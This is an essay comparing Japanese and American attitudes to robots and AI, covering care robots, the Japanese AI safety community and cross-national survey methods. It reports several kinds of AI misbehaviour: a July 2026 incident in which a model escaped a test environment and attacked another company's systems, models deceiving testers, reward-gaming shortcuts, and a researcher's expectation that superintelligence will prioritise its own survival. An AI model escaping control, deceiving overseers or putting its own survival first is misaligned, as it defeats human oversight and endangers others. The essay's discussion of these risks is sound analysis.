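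This argument explains why the image spread, but not how it began. Tezuka drew Astro Boy half a century before Honda used his birthday, and American reporters were writing about Japan's love of robots 25 years before Innovation 25. Publicity also works only if people are willing to listen. The best test would be surveys that asked the same question before and after a campaign, and the government's 80% target would have been a good opportunity to run them.

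### Too few workers

Officials themselves usually say they want robots because Japan is running out of workers. Its population fell for the 14th year in a row in 2024 (Gioino 2026, *'No one's raising their hand'*). The labour ministry estimates that the country will need about 570,000 more care workers by 2040 than it had in 2022.

The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026), a set of slides on AI policy, reports that the working-age population outside Tokyo has shrunk by about 15 million in 30 years. The slides include an estimate that robots, self-driving vehicles and AI could save 17.2% of working time, equal to the work of about 12 million people. Japanese officials present this estimate as good news, though it would cause alarm in a country with high unemployment.

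The same reasoning lies behind the government's newest plan, the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* ("AI Robotics Strategy"). It aims for more than 30% of the world market and sales of ¥20 trillion by 2040, and lists care among the fields where robots could spread. An accompanying Cabinet Secretariat package, *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, sets a target of ten million AI robots working in Japan by then. According to eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, the industry ministry has commissioned a ¥380 billion project this fiscal year to develop the AI. The government wants to sell robots as well as use them, so the labour shortage is not its only motive.

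Evidence from other countries supports the demographic explanation of robot use. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the differences between countries in investment in industrial robots. Factories buy machines when there are too few middle-aged workers for manual jobs. This explanation applies to Germany and South Korea as well as Japan, and it does not depend on assumptions about religion.

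Japan has responded to its shortage of workers with immigration as well as robots. Labour ministry figures show about 490,000 foreign workers in 2008 and 2.3 million in 2024, and in 2019 the government created a new visa for fields that include care. Far more immigrants have arrived than household robots, although the Inobes managed without immigrants. *Robots Instead of Immigrants* describes Japan as choosing machines in place of foreigners, and says this risks isolating the country further. In the United States, more than a quarter of care workers are immigrants, which may be one reason why American officials have written less about nursing robots.

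Japan's ageing population explains its investment in robots much better than it explains Japanese attitudes to robots and AI. Italy's population is nearly as old, but in Pew's 2025 survey Italians were as worried about AI as Americans were. The Japanese were also worried about jobs, which would be unexpected if a shortage of workers made people relaxed about automation.

*In Advanced and Emerging Economies Alike, Worries About Job Automation* (Wike and Stokes, 2018) reports a Pew survey of 9,670 people in nine countries, including Japan, and compares the results with answers Pew collected in the United States between 2015 and 2017. Every row of the table except the first is about what would happen if robots and computers did much of the work that people do now.

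| Statement | Japan (%) | United States (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Robots and computers will probably or definitely do much of today's human work within 50 years | 89 | 65 |
| Ordinary people would have a hard time finding jobs | 74 | Not asked |
| Inequality would be much worse | 83 | 76 |
| The economy would be much more efficient | 74 | 43 |
| There would be new, better-paying jobs | 35 | 25 |

The Japan Times compared these results with Society 5.0 and concluded that the government's optimism "is not reaching, or resonating with, the general public". That is right about jobs and inequality but less so about efficiency, where the Japanese were the most optimistic of the publics surveyed. Most people in Japan seem to have believed the government's claim that robots would work, but doubted that they themselves would benefit.

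People under 30 in Japan were significantly more worried about jobs than older people, which fits the economist Masayuki Morikawa's finding about younger workers and AI. In Japan, 63% of respondents thought the government had a lot of responsibility for preparing workers, compared with 35% of Americans, who more often gave that responsibility to individuals. The American answers are older and some questions were worded differently, so small differences between the two countries mean little.

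### Three robots in a nursing home

Nursing homes are the best place to compare the plans with practice, because the government made care a priority and spent heavily on it. The anthropologist James Wright estimates that the national government alone had spent more than $300 million on developing care robots by 2018. In *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), he reports on his study of both the engineers who developed the robots and the staff who tried them.

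Wright watched a nursing home in Kanagawa, next to Tokyo, try three robots. One of them, Hug, lifted people out of bed, a task in which the New Robot Strategy had promised to end back injuries. Care workers stopped using Hug after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long and few residents could use it comfortably.

Pepper, the humanoid robot that Castelo and Sarvary described to their participants, led exercise sessions. Residents followed only when a care worker stood beside it and did the movements too, so the sessions still took up staff time.

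Paro, a robot seal, was more popular with staff and residents. But one resident became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it, and another tried to pull off its fur, so staff had to watch them closely. Affection for the robot made extra work here, although the popular claim treats such affection as Japan's great advantage.

Wright concluded that the robots did not save labour, because staff had to fetch, clean, charge, explain and supervise them, then put them away. He also fears that homes will reorganise care around machines, leaving workers with less skilled jobs and less time to talk to residents. One home cannot represent the country, and better machines might do better. But Wright cites a survey of more than 9,000 care institutions in which only about 10% had introduced any care robot by 2019, which suggests that the staff he studied were not unusually reluctant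 to use them.

Economists who studied larger numbers of homes found more benefits. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), by Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, examines how robots affect staffing. Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, because a well-run home might both buy robots and attract staff. The economists therefore made use of differences in how generously prefectures subsidized robots. If homes in more generous prefectures bought more robots and also ended up with different staffing, the robots were probably the reason.

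Homes that adopted robots because of the subsidies employed more care workers and nurses, mostly on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff. Regular nurses earned somewhat less per month, perhaps because they worked fewer night shifts. These results could be biased, because prefectures with the worst shortages may have offered the most money. But a later study by the same economists followed homes over time and also found that staff numbers and retention rose with robot use. Homes with robots had fewer residents in restraints and fewer with pressure sores.

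These results are compatible with Wright's. Neither he nor the economists found robots replacing carers, which was the hope behind the plans. They differ on whether robots make the work better, which probably depends on the robot. In the later study, the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring systems, such as sensors that alert staff when a resident gets out of bed. A sensor saves night nurses some of their rounds, and staff don't have to move it around. It also has no face and does not move, so many people would not call it a robot, and they can accept it without any special feeling for machines.

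The government is still funding a robot closer to Inobe-kun, a humanoid care robot called AIREC, through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) under the Moonshot programme. At the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, its developers showed it helping a person to put on socks, turn over in bed and sit up. They have built the parts for a more lifelike version, with soft skin that senses touch, but have not finished combining them. The project also compares how willing people in different regions and cultures are to accept such robots, and will use the results in the design.

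## The debate on AI catastrophe among Japanese researchers

Koichi Takahashi, who works on AI and biology at the national research institute RIKEN, was one of the experts behind Japan's 2017 draft guidelines for AI developers, which included advice on shutting systems down. Seven years later, he thought the country was missing an opportunity. Takahashi (2024) wrote in *Building an AI Safety Research Ecosystem in Japan* that discussion in Japan had concentrated on immediate problems such as bias, copyright and fake news, and paid relatively little attention to long-term risks. Few Japanese researchers worked on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals match what people intend. In the United States, Britain and Canada, the number of independent AI safety non-profits was growing.

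Japanese researchers do work on another kind of safety. Sekine (2025), in *大規模言語モデル（LLM）における安全性対策* ("Safety Measures for Large Language Models"), describes a Japanese language model that listed methods when asked for a very cruel way to commit murder. After his group trained it on a few hundred safety examples, it refused. Such training makes a model harder to misuse, but does little about a system that pursues goals of its own.

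Many Japanese researchers may not have heard the argument that AI poses an existential risk. The best-documented attempt to present it to them took place in Tokyo in March 2023.

### Two days in Tokyo

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, and Araya, a Tokyo company that works on AI and neuroscience, organised the first Japan AI Alignment Conference. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for work on existential risk, gave them a grant. In their announcement, *Japan AI Alignment Conference*, the companies said they wanted to explain the problem of controlling AI to Japanese researchers and to show Western researchers different ideas about safety.

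There were 27 participants from Japan, 21 from the West and 17 online. The guest list in Conjecture and Araya's *Event details* included RIKEN, the University of Tokyo and OpenAI. According to the *JAC2023 Agenda*, Ryota Kanai, the head of Araya, discussed AI safety in the West and Japan on the first morning with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who has given large sums to AI safety. The afternoon included a question session with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who thinks that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) would probably kill everyone.

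The main disagreement was about control. A senior RIKEN researcher said it was "obviously impossible to control a superintelligence" but that living alongside one seemed possible. Conjecture's *Japan AI Alignment Conference Postmortem* reports that Japanese researchers take machine consciousness quite seriously as a subject, whereas Western researchers seldom discuss it.

In a survey after the conference, 91% of respondents said they would recommend it to a friend. Nearly all the Japanese respondents said they had learned about alignment, and most respondents expressed urgency and concern about it. Western participants found the event less helpful. These answers are only weak evidence that attendees changed their minds, since people who spend a weekend at an alignment conference are probably already interested in the subject, and guests tend to be polite to their hosts.

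Conjecture could not tell whether the conference would have a lasting effect. It described a "World A", in which a few students and companies would go on chatting about alignment without contributing much, and a "World B", in which the group would grow and produce valuable research. Conjecture thought it should probably not hold more such events if it was in World A.

There has been some growth since. Araya hired at least one researcher to work on alignment full-time. By June 2024 Takahashi was chairing the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), a non-profit that Kanai co-founded, which had about 100 active members in its online workspace. *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo* (Blaine, 2024) describes another conference that year, which local groups ran themselves.

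### Did religion get in the way?

Conjecture attributed some of the difficulty to "ontology barriers", meaning different starting assumptions about what exists. It wrote that, on the surface, Japan is optimistic about technology and expects AI to live in harmony with people. At a deeper level, it said, assumptions from Buddhism and Shinto lead people to conclude that a superintelligence will be conscious and "aligned by default", so nobody has to make it benign.

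Bill Benzon, who had asked in 2022 who was losing sleep over rogue AI, replied "YES" in the comments. He recommended Schodt's book and his own essays on Tezuka, and a member of the organising team thanked him for substantiating their intuitions. But his examples were again about robots, so they did not establish what AI researchers believe about superintelligence.

The RIKEN researcher's remark also fits the explanation poorly. Someone who expects a superintelligence to be benign by default has little reason to worry about whether people can control it. Saying that life alongside an uncontrollable machine "seems possible" is also much more cautious than saying it will go well.

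The survey also casts doubt on the idea that centuries of religion had convinced these researchers that superintelligence was safe, since two days of talks left most respondents concerned. Their concern is easier to understand if many of them were hearing the argument properly for the first time. Conjecture admits that its introductory talk was too quick and too technical. All the participants spoke English, but some were not comfortable in it. Participants also complained that the word "alignment" translates badly into Japanese, which made the idea of a "misaligned" system harder to grasp.

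Researchers may also have commercial reasons to avoid talk of catastrophe. In *AIスタートアップと社会* ("AI Start-ups and Society"), his slides for a government panel, Kanai wrote that Araya makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and that misplaced alarm about AI could make useful technology harder to introduce. Many American company founders would say the same. But Kanai also called for careers in the technical side of AI ethics, including teaching AI human values, and later co-hosted the conference.

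### Yamakawa's reasons

Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo has probably done more than anyone else to make existential risk a Japanese research subject. He chairs the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit organisation he co-founded in 2015 that promotes AI modelled on the brain, and he is a director of ALIGN. In an online discussion about how to promote alignment in Japan, Yamakawa listed eight reasons why the country has been passive about existential risk. He called the first four cultural:

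- Polytheism and friendly cartoons encourage people to see AI as a partner, so they underestimate the danger.
- *Sontaku*, the habit of guessing what superiors want and acting on it, discourages people from pointing out risks.
- People prefer to discuss specific situations, such as how to write a regulation, and find abstract arguments about extinction hard to engage with.
- Japan's "agile governance", which relies on flexible responses, tends to delay action on distant dangers.
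- People do not realise how quickly AI is progressing.
- The danger is so large that it does not feel real.
- Most of the discussion is in English.
- Japan has little presence in AI technology or in thinking about its risks, so foreigners expect little from it.

Only the first of these reasons is the popular claim. *Sontaku* could keep researchers quiet even if they were frightened. This would be easy to test, because if it were true, researchers should express more concern in an anonymous survey than at a conference in front of their professors. The fifth and sixth reasons apply in any country. Agile governance is a government policy, so it can change much faster than a religion can.

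The last two reasons are practical, and the eighth may matter more than Yamakawa suggests. According to Tasuku Kashiwamura, an analyst quoted in Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*, Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI in its cyber defences. An engineer in San Francisco who trains such a model may see it deceive its testers and tell her friends about it months before a researcher in Osaka reads about it in English.

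Japan is also behind in AI, and officials who worry about this are hard to persuade that the technology is advancing too quickly. In June 2026 the digital minister, Hisashi Matsumoto, warned that Japan could become an "AI colony" if it fell behind (Stanciuc, 2026, *Japan risks becoming an ‘AI colony’, its digital minister warns*). The government now plans to declare its aim to be the leading AI nation after the United States and China, according to *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

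### Living with something nobody controls

Yamakawa's proposal shows that a Japanese researcher can draw on the idea of friendly machines and still be very pessimistic. In *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*, Yamakawa (2024) assumes that people will not be able to control superintelligence as they wish. He expects such a system to put its own survival first and consideration for humanity second, because surviving helps with almost any goal. He therefore wants researchers to prepare for a world dominated by superintelligence.

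They would study what a superintelligence might want, including when it would no longer need people, and look for ways to influence it. They would also help human societies adapt, for example by spreading power out so that no single AI could seize all of it. Some of his suggestions are far from harmonious. He considers deceiving a superintelligence into believing that humanity has various off switches, though he warns that this could destroy trust between the two sides.

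An earlier paper, Yamakawa and Matsuo's *Life revolution scenario*, went further and proposed handing leadership to a society of digital life forms, so that life could survive technologies too powerful for people to manage. Yutaka Matsuo is one of Japan's best-known AI researchers, so the idea did not come from the fringes of the profession.

In June 2025 Yamakawa published a one-sentence manifesto stating that humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is for people and AIs to live in symbiosis and protect each other's well-being. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes a meeting in Tokyo a month later where he explained the plan. AI systems would develop ethics favourable to humanity, an "immune system" of AIs would restrain rogue ones, and people and AIs would sign a mutual defence treaty. Groups of people the AIs trusted would help manage a gradual transfer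 of government.

| | Lasting human control | Yamakawa's symbiosis |
|---|---|---|
| Can people control a superintelligence? | They must learn how before building one | Probably not |
| What restrains a dangerous AI? | Testing, monitoring and the power to switch it off | Mainly other AIs and the ethics they develop |
| Who governs in the end? | People | AIs, after a period of joint rule |
| What if the plan fails? | People may lose everything | People may lose everything |

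An obvious objection is that a superintelligence might have no reason to keep its side of the bargain. When someone asked Yamakawa what people could offer AIs, he answered that biological societies have become robust over a very long time and that AIs could learn from them. This might give AIs a reason to preserve humanity while they study it, but it is a weak reason for a permanent alliance. A commenter on *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto* objected that equal coexistence would require solving the alignment or control problem first, since otherwise the superintelligence would eventually do something catastrophic. Another replied that the manifesto implies spending more on alignment and also prepares for AI that is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile.

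The objection seems right about the "immune system", because AIs can protect people from rogue AIs only if someone has made the protectors trustworthy. Yamakawa (2025), in *Proposing a Vision for the "Necessary Alliance for Intelligence Advancement"*, hypothesizes that advanced AI may come to hold benevolent values under certain conditions. If researchers have to create those conditions, much of the work would amount to alignment. But the reply also has a point, because people who rely entirely on keeping control have no plan for losing it, and Yamakawa is at least trying to write one.

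Culture has some influence on this debate. Yamakawa acknowledges that being Japanese has shaped his proposal, and the manifesto appeals to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots as companions. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who signed early, said he agreed "almost reflexively" and traced this to watching *Astro Boy* as a child. At the Tokyo meeting, participants compared a world of many AIs with the "eight million gods" of Shinto. However, these men believe that AI could destroy humanity. Their culture seems to have affected which remedy they prefer, but there is little sign that it made them less afraid.

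Not everyone in Japan accepted the remedy either. The organisers held the meeting for people who were interested in the manifesto but had not signed it. Some feared that AI would improve too fast for any partnership to form, and employees of AI companies were reluctant to sign because their employers officially describe AI as a tool. The manifesto attracted dozens of signatures, including some from influential safety researchers abroad, according to the NDTV column *Make the Robot Your Colleague, Not Overlord*. It made less of an impression on LessWrong, the main English-language forum for debate about AI catastrophe, where it scored 7 in reader votes. Yamakawa's other posts there scored between −7 and 19.

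### An institute, and a shortage of money

Japan's government founded its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, after Britain and the United States had founded theirs. The institute is part of a public agency that promotes information technology. It compares Japanese standards with American ones and writes guides to testing AI systems, including by "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Most of this work helps companies use AI safely, and only some of it concerns the risk of humans losing control of AI.

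The institute is growing fast. Esa Koskinen, the volunteer director of AI Safety Tokyo, reported in 2026 that the institute's extra funding had risen from ¥380 million in the 2024 fiscal year to ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) in 2025. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, some part-time, and the prime minister wants about 200. It had not published any tests of the most advanced models, and it does not give grants.

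Koskinen complains that hardly any money reaches anyone else. Most of the independent groups rely on volunteers. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026 and won only tiny grants for hiring venues. He knows roughly a dozen people who came to Japan from abroad, researched AI safety for six months or so, failed to find funding and left the field. The conference that local groups started in Tokyo moved to Oxford in 2026. Koskinen estimates that $2.1 million would let Japanese organisations hire about 35 researchers and 10 other staff in 2027, at roughly half what they would cost in the United States.

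He acknowledges that he runs one of the groups that would benefit, so his estimates may be generous. The failed applications are harder to dismiss. They show that some researchers in Japan want to work on AI catastrophe but have no funding to do so.

An engineer in Tokyo who works under contract on the institute's plans for testing advanced models thinks instead that Japan lacks a strategy, and that money changes nothing without one. Singapore decided to specialise in checking AI systems that companies already use, and South Korea's institute tests the country's own models every six months. Japan has not chosen a speciality, and its officials do not seem to know what they want from the institute.

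Both men could be right about different organisations. The institute has plenty of money but, if the engineer is correct, no clear purpose, while the volunteers lack the money for what they want to do. Neither explanation has much to do with religion. Koskinen mentions culture, but he thinks it could help, because people in Japan value safety and use technology cautiously. He says they aren't concerned about existential risk because they have hardly heard of it, and that politicians who want to learn about it have too little to read in Japanese.

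### After the break-in of July 2026

If Koskinen is right, news of an AI escaping human control should have changed the discussion in Japan. In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of a closed test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A major Japanese newspaper put the story on its front page the next day.

Japanese journalists were still writing about the incident in October. In *OpenAI幹部が明かす“AI暴走事故”の教訓 “安全運転”のカギは*, an interview with an OpenAI executive for the technology site ITmedia, Shimada (2026) called it an "AI runaway accident". According to News On Japan's *Rapid AI Advances Raise Questions Over Safety*, Yoichi Onishi of the broadcaster TBS explained how such accidents happen by comparing a runner and an AI that are both told to finish a marathon first. The runner will train harder, but the AI might take a taxi. Western alignment researchers have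 made this point for years, and Onishi evidently expected a Japanese audience to follow it.

The government's language has changed as well. In June, before the break-in, it drafted a revision of its six-month-old AI Basic Plan that stressed the danger of people using AI for cyberattacks, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In November, Prime Minister Takaichi told a meeting hosted by France that advanced AI was creating new security problems, and named "loss of control" alongside cyberattacks, as *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports. The phrase was not in the science minister's list of risks 16 months earlier. She may have been adopting her hosts' vocabulary, and one speech doesn't establish that government policy has changed.

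### How the American debate grew

Concern about AI catastrophe also arose unevenly in the United States, where a fairly small number of people built it up over two decades. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded an institute to bring about superintelligence sooner. He then decided superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, and the institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned to preventing disaster. In 2009 he started LessWrong. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, took the argument to a much wider public with *Superintelligence* (2014).

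Donors funded jobs for people working on AI risk. Tallinn helped to found research centres in Britain and the United States, and Elon Musk gave one of them, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million in 2015. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, have since given hundreds of millions of dollars to work on AI risk through their foundation. A graduate student in California who worried about superintelligence could therefore find a fellowship, then a salaried job, and colleagues who took her concern seriously. Some members of this community went on to found or join the leading AI companies. In September 2026 the heads of such companies warned the United Nations Security Council of the risks AI poses to humanity, according to Japan Today's *AI leaders warn U.N. of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

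Many American researchers have rejected the argument. Andrew Ng, who led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, said in 2015 that worrying about killer robots was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Dai's *The Artificiality of Alignment* complains of "credulous, breathless coverage" of existential risk and argues that public debate confuses speculative dangers with current harms. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers worldwide, and the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%. So the RIKEN researchers who had given the subject little thought before 2023 may have been closer to the average American computer scientist than to the Americans who flew to Tokyo to meet them.

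That makes the conference a poor comparison of two national cultures. Conjecture invited its Western guests largely from organisations that work on alignment, while Araya invited Japanese brain scientists and researchers from universities and companies. Conjecture would probably have met many of the same difficulties if it had asked Yudkowsky to speak to roboticists in Pittsburgh.

Unlike religion, an organised community explains why concern is so concentrated among Americans, why it is strong in secular Britain, and why it grew in Japan after 2023. It explains less well why the community formed where it did. This was partly because rich technology investors lived nearby, but American culture may also have made those investors more willing to listen. Japan also had Yamakawa's initiative from 2015 and the guidelines on controllability from 2017, but neither led to a movement.

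Spending Koskinen's $2.1 million on 35 researchers in Tokyo would be a cheap way to find out more. If other Japanese scientists began to take existential risk seriously over the next few years, it would look as though Japan had mainly lacked money and organisation. If the 35 published for years and their colleagues were still unconcerned, the case for a cultural explanation would be much stronger.

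## What a comparison of two countries can and cannot show

Most researchers who have tested the popular claim compared Japan with one or two Western countries. The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP), in which research institutes ask people in their own countries the same questions, allows a much wider comparison. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) reports the ISSP's first results on AI, from about 42,000 adults in 29 countries.

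Participants said how worried they were about machines taking over many human jobs in the next ten years. They also rated, from 0 to 10, how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car and having a robot operate on them. Bautista and colleagues counted answers from 0 to 3 as "uncomfortable".

| | Average of 29 countries | United States | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about jobs | About 60% | 68% | Nearly half |
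| Uncomfortable in a driverless car | 57% | 66% | Below average |
| Uncomfortable with a robot surgeon | About half | 55% | Below average |

The Japanese figure for jobs comes from Kobayashi and Murata (2025), *How People Deal with the Advancement of Digitalization*, a report by the broadcaster NHK, which belongs to the ISSP. The American figures for cars and surgery come from raw counts on two General Social Survey pages, *aidrive* and a matching page on operations. These counts are unweighted, unlike the data Bautista and colleagues use, so the figures could be off by a few points. Bautista and colleagues describe Japan and South Korea as consistently more comfortable with both cars and surgery.

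This is good evidence that people in Japan trust some machines more than Americans do, but it doesn't show that they trust AI in general. Kobayashi and Murata found that 70% of people in Japan were uncomfortable that they couldn't check whether AI-generated information is accurate. Kavli IPMU's *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel* (2022) describes an earlier survey, which found that the Japanese were more concerned about AI that fights crime, while Americans and Germans were more concerned about AI in entertainment.

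A question's wording affects the answers as much as the use of AI it asks about. Around half of the people in NHK's survey picked health care from a list of fields where they expected AI to be useful, yet only 20% of Ipsos's respondents in Japan said AI would improve people's health. Picking health care from a list is easier than predicting that AI will make people healthier.

### How much depends on the country

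Bautista and colleagues calculated that only 5 to 7% of the variation in attitudes is between countries, and the rest is between people in the same country. Such a small share is compatible with large gaps between national averages, so nationality could still matter.

The percentage is an intraclass correlation, the share of all variation in answers that lies between countries rather than between people within them. The researchers used a logistic model because each answer falls into one of two groups, such as "worried" or "not worried". The model works with the logarithm of the odds. If 50% of people are worried, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0. The model estimates how widely these log-odds vary between countries.

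Within a country, the model treats each person as having a hidden degree of worry, and as giving the answer "worried" if it is high enough. It assumes that these hidden degrees follow a bell-shaped curve called the logistic distribution, whose variance is always π²/3, or about 3.29. The formula is therefore:

intraclass correlation = between-country variance ÷ (between-country variance + π²/3)

Suppose the result is 6%, and 50% of people are worried in an average country:

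1. The between-country variance must be 0.06 ÷ 0.94 × 3.29, which is about 0.21.
2. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.46.
3. A country one standard deviation above average has log-odds of 0.46, which means odds of about 1.58 to 1. That is 61% of people.
4. A country one standard deviation below average comes out at 39%.

Two ordinary countries can be 22 points apart even though 94% of the variation lies within countries. Some real gaps are larger. About 43% of people in Finland were worried about jobs, compared with 82% in the Philippines.

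Nationality is still a poor predictor of any one person's answer. If "nearly half" in Japan means 48%, and we pick one American and one Japanese person at random, there is a 35% chance that only the American is worried about jobs and a 15% chance that only the Japanese person is. There is a 50% chance that they give the same answer.

The share of variation between countries includes any differences in how the institutes ran their surveys, as well as differences in wealth, age and news, so it is not a measure of culture. The share within countries includes the effects of people misreading the question or answering in a bad mood.

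### People who avoid strong answers

Japan's apparent ease with driverless cars could partly come from its response style, a tendency to use a rating scale in a certain way whatever the question. People in two towns could be equally uneasy about these cars but answer differently. In the first town, half answer 2 and half answer 6. In the second, everyone avoids strong answers and chooses the midpoint, 4. Both towns average 4, but a survey would count half the people in the first town as "uncomfortable" and nobody in the second.

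People in Japan and the United States may use rating scales differently. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed how more than 5,000 high school students used 57 seven-point scales. Students in Sendai and Taipei chose the midpoint more often than students in Canada and the United States, and the Americans chose the ends most often. But the differences were small and generally did not alter comparisons of the countries' averages.

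Lee and colleagues (2002) found that Japanese and Chinese participants chose the midpoint of a scale more often than Americans did when a question involved admitting to a positive emotion. Researchers who ask people how much they like robots may therefore underestimate how much Japanese respondents like them.

Even a small tendency can matter when researchers report the percentage of people beyond a cut-off, as most pollsters do. A 2024 survey called Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence asked people how much they trusted self-driving cars. Nana Bianca's *Which Countries Trust Self-Driving Cars the Most?* reproduces the answers:

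| Trust in self-driving cars | Japan (%) | United States (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| A lot | 12 | 13 | 47 |
| A little | 65 | 30 | 35 |
| Not at all | 21 | 51 | 10 |

A journalist could report that Americans trust these cars more than the Japanese do (19% to 14%, adding the top two rows), or that Americans are more than twice as likely to reject them (the bottom row). Both are true because most people in Japan gave the mild answer in between.

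Response style could change the ISSP result. Of the 1,566 Americans who rated driverless cars, 711 answered 0, the lowest possible score. If we move every American answer halfway towards the midpoint of 5, the share who count as uncomfortable falls from 66% to 51%, even though no one's opinion of the cars has changed. This correction is extreme, but it shows that response style alone could produce a 15-point gap.

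But those habits can't explain everything. People who like strong answers should choose 10 as well as 0, but only 46 Americans chose 10. So most of those who answered 0 probably dislike the idea of riding in such a car.

Researchers could settle much of this by comparing the two countries at the other end of the scale. About 12% of Americans gave driverless cars a 7 or higher. If clearly more people in Japan did so, a preference for mild answers could not explain the difference. Researchers could also remove the midpoint. *RESPONSE CATEGORIES AND POTENTIAL CULTURAL BIAS* (1998) found that managers from China, Japan and Hong Kong were less likely to answer in the middle when scales had an even number of choices.

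The evidence does not support treating moderate answers as a fixed East Asian trait. Research Live's *Lost in translation?* reports that people in Japan used the midpoint unusually often, but people in China answered quite differently. Che and Lee, in *Examining Midpoint Response Style among Korean Americans*, note that many researchers have assumed that East Asians prefer midpoints, but few have demonstrated it. Many Americans also chose the middle answer when Pew offered one. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five American surveys with different wording and found more negative than positive views in every one. Such comparisons are a good way to check that a result does not depend on one set of answer choices.

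### "Nervous" in Japanese

Translation can also create or hide a difference between the countries. Ipsos asks whether AI products make people "nervous", a word with no single Japanese equivalent. *Fuan* is unease about what might happen, and *kinchō* is the tension someone feels before an exam or a speech. If a pollster used *kinchō*, people who felt only *fuan* about AI would say no, and Japanese respondents would seem less worried than they are.

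The ISSP has the same problem with "comfortable". According to GESIS's *International Social Survey Programme*, member countries translate a questionnaire written in British English. Researchers could test a translation by randomly giving bilingual people either the English or the Japanese version. If those who got the Japanese version seemed calmer, the wording would be responsible. Pew also found much more worry in the United States when it asked about being "concerned", so a badly chosen translation of "nervous" is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

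Even when a survey question is translated perfectly, people decide for themselves what counts as a lot of worry. Heine, Lehman and colleagues argue in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* that people judge themselves against others like them, usually their compatriots. If a woman in Ohio and a man in Osaka both lie awake over AI once a month, she may call herself fairly relaxed because her friends lie awake every week, and he may call himself very worried because his friends never think about it. If this happens often, the real gap in worry between the two countries is larger than the polls show.

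Heine and colleagues found that questionnaires did not show East Asians to be more collectivist than North Americans, although experts on the cultures agreed that they were. The expected difference grew when the researchers told people whom to compare themselves with, which suggests a reference group effect, in which people rate themselves against those around them. But this argument treats the experts' view as the standard, and experts can share a stereotype. *What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* also objects that the effect is much discussed but little examined, and tests it on data from the ISSP and another international survey. The effect should distort answers about a definite situation, such as riding in a driverless car, less than answers about whether one is a worried person.

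### Equal fear, unequal scores

Response style, translation and standards of comparison can all break measurement invariance, so that a questionnaire no longer measures the same thing in each country. Suppose a woman in Kobe and a woman in Denver are equally afraid of AI. Both rate four statements from 1 to 5, and both give the first three a 4. The last statement is "A robot would make me nervous". The woman in Denver gives it a 4 as well, but the Japanese translation uses a stronger word, so the woman in Kobe gives it a 2. The woman in Kobe then averages 3.5 and the woman in Denver 4, which makes Japan look calmer by half a point. When Bartneck and colleagues compared Japanese and American scores on the robot attitude scale, all of the differences were smaller than half a point.

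Statisticians usually check for this in three steps. They test whether the same statements group together in both countries, then whether each statement is as closely linked to the underlying attitude in one country as in the other. Finally, they test whether people with the same underlying attitude give the same average answer to each statement in both countries. The imaginary questionnaire would fail this last test. If a questionnaire passes only the first two, researchers can study which people within Japan are more afraid, but they can't tell whether people in Japan are more afraid on average than people in the United States.

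Researchers need several questions about the same attitude to run these tests. The three ISSP questions are about different things, so researchers can't easily use one to check another. Bautista and colleagues sensibly report them separately.

### Who answers, and when

Pollsters often reach people in different ways in different countries. For its American results, Ipsos (2025) used KnowledgePanel, whose members it recruits from randomly chosen home addresses. In Japan and South Korea, it used panels that people sign up for and "river sampling", which recruits people through links on websites they visit. In NHK's survey, 15% of respondents in Japan did not use the internet. An online poll would miss these people, who are probably less keen on AI than others. The telephone poll that Pew Research Center ran in Japan could reach them, but it is harder to compare with Pew's mostly online American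 poll.

The ISSP's methods also varied between countries, and its institutes collected the data between late 2022 and early 2026. Someone who answered at the start of that period might never have heard of ChatGPT. According to GESIS, the ISSP's data files record how each survey reached people, and recent files also include the interview date. Researchers can therefore check whether a country still stands out when compared only with countries that used the same method in the same year.

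### Why two countries are too few

Even if all these problems were solved and people in Japan did prove more at ease with driverless cars than Americans, the comparison would not show why. Shinto could be the reason, but so could experience with trains. Passengers in Tokyo have ridden the driverless Yurikamome line since 1995, and daily train commuters are used to giving up control of the vehicle. Americans are more likely to drive themselves. The two countries also differ in the age of their populations, crime, health insurance and newspaper coverage of accidents.

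With only two countries, every one of these differences fits the result perfectly, just as a straight line fits any two points. Surveying more people in each country would measure the gap more precisely, but it would not show which difference caused it.

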